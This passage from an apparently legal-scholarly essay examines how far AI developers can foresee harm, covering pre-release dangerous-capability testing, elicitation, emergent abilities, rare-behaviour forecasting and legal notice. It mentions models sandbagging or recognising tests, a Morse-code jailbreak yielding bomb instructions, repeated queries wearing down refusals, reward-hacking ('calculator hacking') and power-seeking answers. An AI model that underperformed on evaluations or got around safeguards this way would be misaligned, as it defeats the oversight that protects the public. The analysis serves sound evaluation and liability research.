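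The word "unpredictable" also covers two different situations. A new melody may be unpredictable because no person composed it, which is a reason to doubt that it has an author. If it happens to match an existing song that played no part in the training, there is no infringement either, because the developer did not copy the song. A regurgitated lyric is unpredictable only in the sense that nobody knew when it would appear. A person wrote it and the developer trained the model on it, so the developer cannot use its unpredictability to argue that it has no author or was not copied.

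Unpredictability can still help a developer indirectly in the United States. It may reduce the damages and support an argument that an unusual prompt, rather than the developer's design, caused the copying. If a court accepts that the user made the copy, *Cox* protects the developer unless it intended its service to be used for infringement. In Munich, the 2021 extraction study was enough for the court to find OpenAI negligent. In an American case over a user who had deliberately extracted a book, the same study would show only that OpenAI knew extraction was possible, which is not enough for liability under *Cox*.

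## What capability tests before release can reveal

The Munich judges relied on published research to decide what OpenAI knew about memorisation. Evidence about a model's dangerous abilities comes more often from evaluations that the developer or an outside group it invites runs before release. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task, the developer knows the model can do it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have failed for a reason that would not stop a determined user.

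### From an imagined attack to a release decision

An evaluation usually starts with a threat model, a description of how the AI model could contribute to harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses cyberattacks as its example. In one of its threat models, a person with some technical knowledge but no hacking expertise uses an AI model to find and exploit security flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid.

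Testers next work out which abilities the attack requires, which here are finding a flaw and exploiting it. Letting a model attack a real power grid would be dangerous, so testers give it proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that need similar skills. For hacking, these are often capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a deliberately insecure computer system and find a hidden piece of text. Goemans and colleagues say the developer should justify its choice of exercises, for example by citing expert opinion or checking how people of known skill perform on them.

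The model must also not have seen the answers in training. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes how OpenAI dealt with this in a biology test called Bio-Probe. The company collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, and the model had to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis.

The testers then decide how much effort to put into elicitation, run the tasks and score them. They may let the model work alone, or run an uplift study, which compares volunteers who have the model with volunteers who don't. If the attack has several stages, they also have to combine the results. For example, if a model finds a usable flaw in 30% of systems and can exploit 20% of the flaws it finds, it would complete the whole attack on about 6% of systems (0.3 × 0.2). The multiplication is valid only if the 20% comes from flaws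 the model found itself, since flaws that testers chose may be easier or harder to exploit. Balesni and colleagues note that evaluators usually combine results implicitly, without assigning probabilities.

The last comparison is with a threshold. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers by skill, and a model crosses their threshold if it lets the non-expert perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up. If the model stays below the threshold, its developer can cite the result as a reason to release it. Otherwise the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. The evaluation does not settle that choice, because it provides evidence mainly about the probability of harm, not about what users would lose. Goemans and colleagues leave benefits out of their analysis and assume somebody has already decided how much risk is acceptable.

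### What an inability argument assumes

A developer that relies on such tests to justify releasing a model is making an inability argument, which claims that the model cannot cause a particular serious harm, even without safeguards and even if someone tries to make it do so. Balesni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied mainly on this argument to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe. Developers can no longer make this argument for every danger. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates both of its GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry. At those levels, OpenAI has to argue that its safeguards work.

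According to Balesni and colleagues, an inability argument needs a complete list of the abilities that could lead to the harm, and tasks that cover all of them. The tasks must be realistic enough to predict what the model will do in use, and testers must elicit something close to its full ability. The argument also fails if the model recognises a test and behaves differently, or deliberately performs badly.

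The company that sold the household agent in the earlier example tested it incompletely, because it never gave the agent a blocked task on a simulated network. A developer can also test for the right danger and still miss it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users wrote to it in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. Any developer would have tested for bomb-making instructions, but this one had not tried Morse code. The same document concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful ability.

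*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the problem of an incomplete list in the notation of sets, where K stands for a set of capabilities and the backslash means "except for":

K(uncharacterised) = K(relevant) \ K(assessed)

The more of a model's abilities remain uncharacterised, the more uncertain it is what the model can do, but this does not prove that the model has a dangerous hidden ability. That fits the rule in *Vassallo* that failing to test is not a separate ground for liability.

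Nobody can test everything, so Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest attacks. They reason that a model that cannot help with those probably cannot help with harder ones. This inference is less safe for AI models than for people, who usually learn the basics of a skill first. Models have uneven abilities, and one that fails an exercise for beginners may still solve one that defeats most professionals.

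Goemans and colleagues accept that their method may miss entirely new kinds of attack, because testers may not foresee what to test for. They propose that the developer watch for such attacks after release, revise its safety case when one appears, and show in advance that it could respond quickly. They think a safety case for an open model needs more foresight, because the developer cannot withdraw the model once people have downloaded it.

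OpenAI has tried to measure models' scientific creativity before release. Turner quotes its explanation that such creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench test has a model invent methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, and grades their accuracy and novelty separately. A high score would suggest that the model might find new dangers, but would not identify them.

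### How hard testers try

The simplest form of elicitation is to ask the model once, in plain words. Testers can also give it tools and scaffolding, meaning software that lets it run code, search the web, keep notes and check its own work. They can let it try many times, or train it further to make it better at the task or to stop it refusing.

Repeated attempts make a large difference when success is easy to recognise. A model that succeeds in 2% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in 50 attempts about 64% of the time. A hacker knows immediately whether a break-in worked and can automate the next attempt. Someone trying to grow a virus may need weeks to find out whether one set of instructions was right, so a 2% success rate helps them much less.

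*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities describes only one test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited those abilities.

Testers set their level of effort by deciding which attackers to imitate. Someone with an ordinary chatbot subscription can write clever prompts and try again, but cannot retrain the model. A government or a well-funded criminal group might be able to retrain a model it has stolen, and anyone with some skill and computing power can retrain one that is free to download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to match its elicitation to the resources of the attackers in each threat model, using fine-tuning, several copies of the model working together, and whatever tools help most. The assessment gave this commitment 75%, deducting marks partly because the company had not stated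 what resources it assumed attackers would have. A court would also need to know which attackers the testers had in mind to judge whether their effort was reasonable.

Davidson and colleagues made an early estimate of the elicitation gap in 2023. For each technique they surveyed, they calculated how much extra computing power in training would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. The published results they used came from models that are now long out of date, so the figures are a reason to expect large gaps but not a reliable estimate for any current model.

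In 2025, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to directly measure the upper limit of the gpt-oss models' dangerous capabilities before the company released them for anyone to download. They trained the larger model further on biology problems, with web search, and on hacking exercises. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already rated below its "High" level in both fields. Further training is a much better test of an open model than plain prompting because it imitates what a capable attacker could do after release, but the result only shows what one team managed with the techniques of 2025.

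Small technical changes also affect scores. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of virology questions, many with images. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests of those models, explains that Anthropic had updated its version of this test to suit newer models. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new version they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so their order reversed. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, which seems right. But with a threshold of 0.57, only Opus 5 would have exceeded it on the old version and only Mythos 5 on the new one.

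Safety training creates a larger problem, because a model that refuses a task gets the same score as a model that cannot do it. Anthropic found that refusals lowered scores on several of its biology tests, so it reported some results from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. Even that version refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks.

### What no successes in 300 trials can show

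Suppose testers run 300 independent trials of a dangerous task and the model fails every time. If its true chance of success in each trial is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)^300. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.00994

If a model fails all 300 trials of a task, testers can say with 95% confidence that it succeeds in less than about 1% of such trials. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a success.

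A bound of 1% may not be low enough. If the true success rate were 1%, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 63% of the time. A model with that rate would still produce the testers' result, 300 failures in a row, about 5% of the time.

The trials also have to be independent. Testers often reach 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each. If the model lacks knowledge that a task requires, it may fail all ten times for the same reason, and the repeats add little information. In the worst case, the testers have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do rises to about 9.5%.

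The formula treats the trials as a random sample of the situations the testers want to know about, so running more of the same trials does not show how the model would do with a different method or kind of task. If all 300 trials used plain prompting, p might be 0.5% with those prompts and 40% after fine-tuning. Likewise, 300 failures to break into old business software would not bound the model's success rate against home heating controllers. The 1% figure applies only to the conditions tested. Any wider claim depends on the assumptions behind the inability argument, which the formula cannot be used to check.

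### A trial with 153 novices

Most tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons use written questions, so they can miss the practical difficulties of laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much more realistic test. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

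The participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was an adeno-associated virus, which laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

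Four people in the AI group completed the three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and came closest to a significant advantage in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of them.

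In this trial, the models did not make novices competent virologists. The models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The trial is good evidence that a model's high score on a written virology test does not prove that a beginner using it could do the laboratory work. A plaintiff who cited such a score to show that a developer in mid-2025 should have foreseen a novice making a virus would have to address these results.

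The result is much weaker as evidence that the models gave no help. The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect. If access had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of the AI group would have finished, and Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have detected that effect only about 36% of the time. Before the trial, they had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

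They also combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but they chose the analysis after the trial, and the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use of the same kind might not have helped. The trial also excluded obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real attack harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The trial did not test an expert with a newer model and specialised tools, and its models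 are now more than a year old.

### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's September 2026 system card shows how a developer turns many such results into one decision. The company sells the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of their successors, explains that Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

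Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts that a well-resourced team would need to develop a new one. For CB-1, Anthropic ran automated tests and compared the scores with levels it had set for a notable result:

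| Test | Notable level | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen, first task | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to obtain a pathogen, second task | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221 (experts' average) | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades safety screening | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | Met for 1 of 10 |

Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed CB-1. It had already been treating earlier models as if they had, so it applied the same protections, including real-time conversation filters. It gave the DNA test little weight because the automatic grader could pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject others that might. Anthropic plans to drop the test, which is reasonable, but the same flaw means that a low score would have been weak support for an inability argument.

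The CB-2 decision depended more on judgment. Experts in biology and chemistry tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help, and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert in either field gave a 4. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated its help 0.

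Another exercise suggested the opposite. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and its partner in the exercise agreed that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

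Replacing scarce expertise is close to what CB-2 describes, yet Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. It cited a lack of original ideas, poor strategic judgment, overconfidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Reviewers had found guessed dose figures and calculations that were off by a factor of ten or more. These are good reasons to doubt that the model could take a new weapon from design to use. Planning how to protect a crop is also easier than producing a working weapon. But the card does not give a number of mistakes or a median rating that would have changed the decision.

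Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes this criticism of the next card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, and wants Anthropic to state what result would have crossed the threshold. In a similar exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2, but doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability before release.

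Without a fixed result for comparison, a developer tends to compare each model with the last one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 partly does this, explaining that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Even if each comparison is fair, a series of modest improvements could add up to a dangerous one. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) updates the company's threshold for novel weapons. A lawyer reading these documents after an injury should therefore pay more attention to the test results than to whether the company found that the model had crossed a threshold.

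### What the results prove about a developer's knowledge

Dated test results are good evidence of what a developer actually knew. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release on 17 November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening, although versions with the full set of safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. If a later OpenAI model caused harm through the same weakness, the company would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned.

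It is harder to use a developer's own results to establish what it could have known, because they come only from the tests it ran, and comment m also counts reasonable tests it skipped. The published material still helps if it describes the elicitation in enough detail for another tester to repeat the work with the methods of the time. A statement that the developer tested "extensively" is not enough for that.

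Outside testers may also know less than the company. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, assessed Mythos 5.2's ability to automate AI research using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. It thought the model probably could not fully automate that work, but said it was uncertain. METR refers readers to a later assessment for which it had much more internal information. It was not paid for the earlier evaluation, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. A finding by METR is therefore useful evidence of what Anthropic knew, but Anthropic may have been able to find out more than METR could with its limited access.

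For some harms, the results don't show what the developer knew or could have known. OpenAI's 2025 tests for help with biological weapons had no bearing on whether ChatGPT would encourage Jacob Irwin's delusions or suggest bromide as a replacement for table salt. A clean result in one field may give a company false confidence about a product that is dangerous in another. But Anthropic's September card also covers suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, so a plaintiff with such an injury would have relevant results to examine.

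A test that finds nothing can help either side, even when it covers the right field. Suppose a developer tests a model for hacking with plain prompts, finds nothing, and releases it. A criminal then uses the model with a well-known scaffold to break into a hospital. The test shows that the developer had anticipated this kind of harm, and a plaintiff would argue that the developer put less effort into looking for it than an ordinary criminal would. If the developer had instead used the best scaffolds available, fine-tuned the model, let it try hundreds of times and still found nothing, the result would be strong evidence that a reasonable tester would have missed the danger too.

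## Whether new abilities and rare behaviours can be predicted

A developer might admit that its testing was inadequate and still argue that nobody could have anticipated the harm, because large models acquire abilities without warning. Legal writers take this possibility seriously. Abungu cites a 2022 paper on "emergent abilities" when explaining that autonomous agents may cause harm in ways no human foresaw, but does not accept this as an excuse. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers' lawyers will argue that harm was impossible to predict, and warns against presuming that developers can predict good outcomes accurately but not bad ones. The research on emergence supports this argument less than those lawyers might hope.

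### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. They plotted test scores for several families of models against the computing power used in training. On simple arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computing power, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On a test covering 57 subjects, including history and law, smaller models did no better than guessing, but models trained with about 30 to 50 times as much computing power scored above chance.

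A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of these jumps to the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the tester gives credit only when every step is right, the model succeeds with probability p^10:

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
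|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model's steady progress on the steps of a task looks like almost no progress and then a leap if the tester records only completed tasks. A small test makes this worse, since a model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on 100 tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting the wrong digits, the jumps became smooth curves. They also found that two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

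Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. They thought this did not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice questions, which have no long answer to get wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple choice has a threshold too, since a model gets no credit until the right option becomes its most probable one. When they rescored the LaMDA family of models by the probability each model gave to the right option, the jumps disappeared.

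In a Stanford HAI article, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer said of human-level AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." That was too confident. Many harms are all-or-nothing, and a hacker who gets nine of ten steps right has not broken in. For the victim, the jump from 11% to 60% is real even if the underlying progress was smooth. The 2023 paper offers developers an earlier warning if they know which steps to measure. Schaeffer was also the lead author of *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), which accepts that specific abilities were still much harder to predict than a model's general accuracy at predicting text.

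Later work suggests that some jumps are not artefacts of scoring. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. At some sizes the models split into two groups, only one of which could add numbers longer than any in its training. The split remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. As the models grew, the share that succeeded rose gradually, so a single series of models could show a sudden jump or a smooth climb depending on the seeds.

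They found a similar split when they randomised the last layer of a small language model 80 times and retrained each copy on the same data. Some copies learned to answer in multiple-choice format and others did not, while a model three times the size did so consistently. Training a commercial model hundreds of times is too expensive, so it is unclear how much luck matters at that scale. If it does matter, a developer planning one large run could estimate only the probability that the model will acquire an ability. That would not make the ability unforeseeable in law, because negligence already depends on probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

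### Forecasts from smaller models and early training

How often ordinary test scores improve predictably with scale depends on the tests and the method. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On others, larger models did worse, scores showed no trend, or performance jumped suddenly. Small changes in set-up could also change the trend. Scores on one common-sense test improved steadily in one research group's experiments but rose and fell in another's. Lourie and colleagues allowed that better techniques might overcome these problems.

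Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success with a simple formula. If Q is a model's accuracy (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests) and C is the computing power used to train it, then

−log Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants that the researchers estimate separately for each test. If ten times the computing power halves the left-hand side, for example, accuracy rises from 50% to about 71%, and another tenfold increase takes it to about 84%. The team estimated the constants from smaller models and then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. Across twelve tests, the predictions missed by two percentage points on average. The average miss was about half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on mathematics word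 problems.

But the researchers left out any model that scored within five points of chance because those results were too noisy to use. Their formula can therefore project an ability that has begun to show, but there is no data to project from if every smaller model fails, which is the situation a defendant would call emergent.

The three researchers who wrote the sceptical 2025 study later helped to develop another method. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), Hu, Pan and colleagues trained a small neural network on records of past training runs. After seeing the first 20% of a new run, it predicted accuracy over the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points on 66 tasks, compared with 3.56 for a standard formula. The older formulas did about four times worse on unfamiliar kinds of model than on familiar ones. The network also gave a range for each prediction, and ranges meant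 to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%. The largest model in these tests had 12 billion parameters.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, propose a way to forecast performance even when models all score zero. They give a model an expert's written solution and measure how well it predicts each successive word or part of a word. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still predict the crucial steps well when given the text before them. Using this measure early in training to predict accuracy after up to 18 times as much computing power, they roughly halved the error of existing methods. A developer could apply the method to a specialist's solution to a dangerous task, and might get a warning before the model could complete the task alone. Patel and colleagues tested ordinary reasoning problems, though, so nobody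 yet knows how early such a warning would come.

Other researchers have tried to predict when an ability will arrive. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues projected how highly people would rate the best models by a given date, then converted those ratings into test scores. They forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and 66% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. For agents with simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task, the forecasts were 54% and 55%. The two SWE-Bench forecasts differ because they assume different levels of elicitation, the effort put into getting the best performance from a model, so a forecast has to specify the level it assumes.

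When the researchers tested this method on past models, it was typically off by about 9.5 percentage points. If scores are rising by two points a month, that error shifts the predicted date by nearly five months. The forecast used only release dates, ratings and test scores, most of them public. A company that released an agent in early 2026 would therefore struggle to argue that the agent's skill at hacking exercises was a surprise.

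### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in a test

The arithmetic of repeated use requires an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs, and a test too small to show the behaviour does not supply one. Testing more can become impractical. To count some rare outputs directly, the team behind *PosteriorBench* (2026) took 50 million answers from a very small model to each of 20 prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead extrapolate from a much smaller sample. Their method has five steps:

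1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer will show the behaviour. Testers can calculate the probability of one specific harmful answer, or ask the same query many times.
3. Convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small values.
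4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one query in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. An invented example shows why it matters:

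| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A tester who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But the trend in the probabilities implies that a set of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful answer about a tenth of the time.

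Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 queries to predict 90,000. Some of the misses were very large, since the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50. Underestimates, which give developers false confidence, made up 34% of the forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

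They also gave a model many instructions about its role, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, and by 14 on questions where no sampled instruction had made that answer the more likely one. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it acts freely.

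These results bear on who is to blame for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would let developers blame the user only if the jailbreak was sophisticated. Jones and colleagues found that a model may eventually answer a query it usually refuses if someone keeps repeating it. A developer that had measured this would find it hard to argue that repeating a query is a sophisticated jailbreak.

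The method assumes that the tested queries resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both sets from the same pool, and did not test what happens when the two differ. Real queries can change because attackers adapt when a model refuses and the public finds new uses for a product. A forecast based on the previous year's conversations could have missed the growth in deeply personal advice that OpenAI described in 2025.

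In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new answers and compared these rates with those after release. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. When a rate changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time.

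The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Most of the large errors arose because the simulation copied the model's tools imperfectly, not because people asked for different things. With perfect copies, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is good evidence that recent conversations resemble the next ones, at least among the ordinary ChatGPT users in the study, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of determined attackers.

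These forecasts have two limitations. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as its predecessor worked about as well overall, although the simulation did better where rates had changed. The researchers also said they could not expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at a rate below about 0.003%. At 500 million uses a week, a behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 15,000 times. Predictions based on public conversations were weaker but still useful, so a plaintiff's expert might be able to reconstruct part of what a developer could have found.

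### What each level of description requires

If a court describes the harm broadly, as injury from a misused or malfunctioning agent, foreseeing it requires only a prediction that models will become more capable and will sometimes misbehave, which was a safe prediction by 2022. Wei and colleagues warned that risks might emerge along with abilities, and mentioned inadvertent deception and harmful content. If a defendant cites their paper to show that an ability was unpredictable, the plaintiff can cite it as a published warning that unexpected risks might emerge too.

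If the court describes the harm more specifically, it may consider whether the developer should have known that this model could break into other devices. Before training, the developer would have to forecast when that ability will appear, and such forecasts are least reliable for abilities that smaller models lack. By the time of release, the developer can test the finished model, and an ability that nobody could have predicted from smaller models may be easy to find. Emergence is therefore a weak defence to a claim about the decision to release. It is stronger if the claim concerns the decision to train the model, or if the ability appeared only after users discovered a better way to elicit it.

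For a rare behaviour, the developer needs a forecast of its rate as well as a test. Even a rough forecast can show that a danger is common enough to warrant a warning. The same forecast may not settle whether omitting a costly safeguard was a breach, because a fivefold error could put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold in Hand's formula.

These methods give probabilities for groups of queries, models or tasks. They cannot predict a particular act, such as an agent turning off one family's heating on a certain night. A court that required foresight of the exact chain of events would therefore excuse nearly every developer, however much forecasting improved. Rane suggests that AI researchers help to decide which risks the law should treat as foreseeable. Researchers can already offer some useful information about kinds of ability and rates of misbehaviour.

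## What incidents and lawsuits show about notice

A developer can anticipate a kind of harm without a forecast if its models have already caused it. In law, a company has notice of a danger once it has information that would lead a reasonable company to recognise the danger or investigate it. The information may come from an accident, a complaint, a published report or an earlier lawsuit. It is evidence of actual knowledge if someone at the company understood it, and of constructive knowledge if nobody did but someone should have.

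### How similar an earlier incident must be

American courts generally let a jury hear about earlier accidents only if they were substantially similar to the one in the case. How strictly they apply this rule depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. In *Jackson v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co.* (1986), in which a truck wheel's rim flew apart and injured a man, a federal appeals court explained that other accidents must closely resemble the plaintiff's if he uses them to prove that the product was dangerous, but can be less similar if he uses them only to prove that the company knew of the danger. An accident with a somewhat different cause is poor evidence of a defect but may still give the company good reason to investigate.

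Near misses can also be evidence. In *Simon v. Town of Kennebunkport* (1980), an elderly woman fell on a pavement in Maine where people working nearby had seen about a hundred others stumble or fall. The state's highest court held that the jury should have heard about those earlier incidents.

In dog-bite law, an owner's liability often depends on whether they knew the dog was dangerous. New York's highest court said in *Collier v. Zambito* (2004) that an owner may have notice of the danger even if the dog has never bitten anyone. Growling, snapping or baring its teeth may be enough, but the dog in that case had only barked at visitors, which the court considered normal. Mild misbehaviour by an AI model is similarly hard to interpret, since some of it foreshadows serious harm and some does not.

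An incident helps a plaintiff show notice only if it happened before the decision the plaintiff criticises. A company can cite a lack of past incidents as evidence that a danger was hard to foresee, although a newly released model has been in use for only a short time.

### When the duty continues after sale

Information that arrives after a sale can create a new duty to warn. Under section 10 of the Products Restatement, a seller must warn if a reasonable seller would. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people in danger, whether they are probably unaware of the risk, whether a warning they could act on would reach them, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. In *Comstock v. General Motors* (1959), General Motors had learned that the brakes on some 1953 Buicks could fail. It told dealers to repair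 the cars that came in but did not tell the owners. Michigan's Supreme Court held that it should have warned them.

Courts are much less willing to require repairs. In *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc.* (1995), the same court refused to impose a duty to recall or repair an industrial press that the maker had sold many years earlier. Section 11 of the Products Restatement covers only sellers that carelessly handle a recall, whether the government ordered it or they started it voluntarily. California's standard jury instructions go further and allow a claim for negligently failing to recall or retrofit a product. That could matter to OpenAI, which faces many of its injury suits there.

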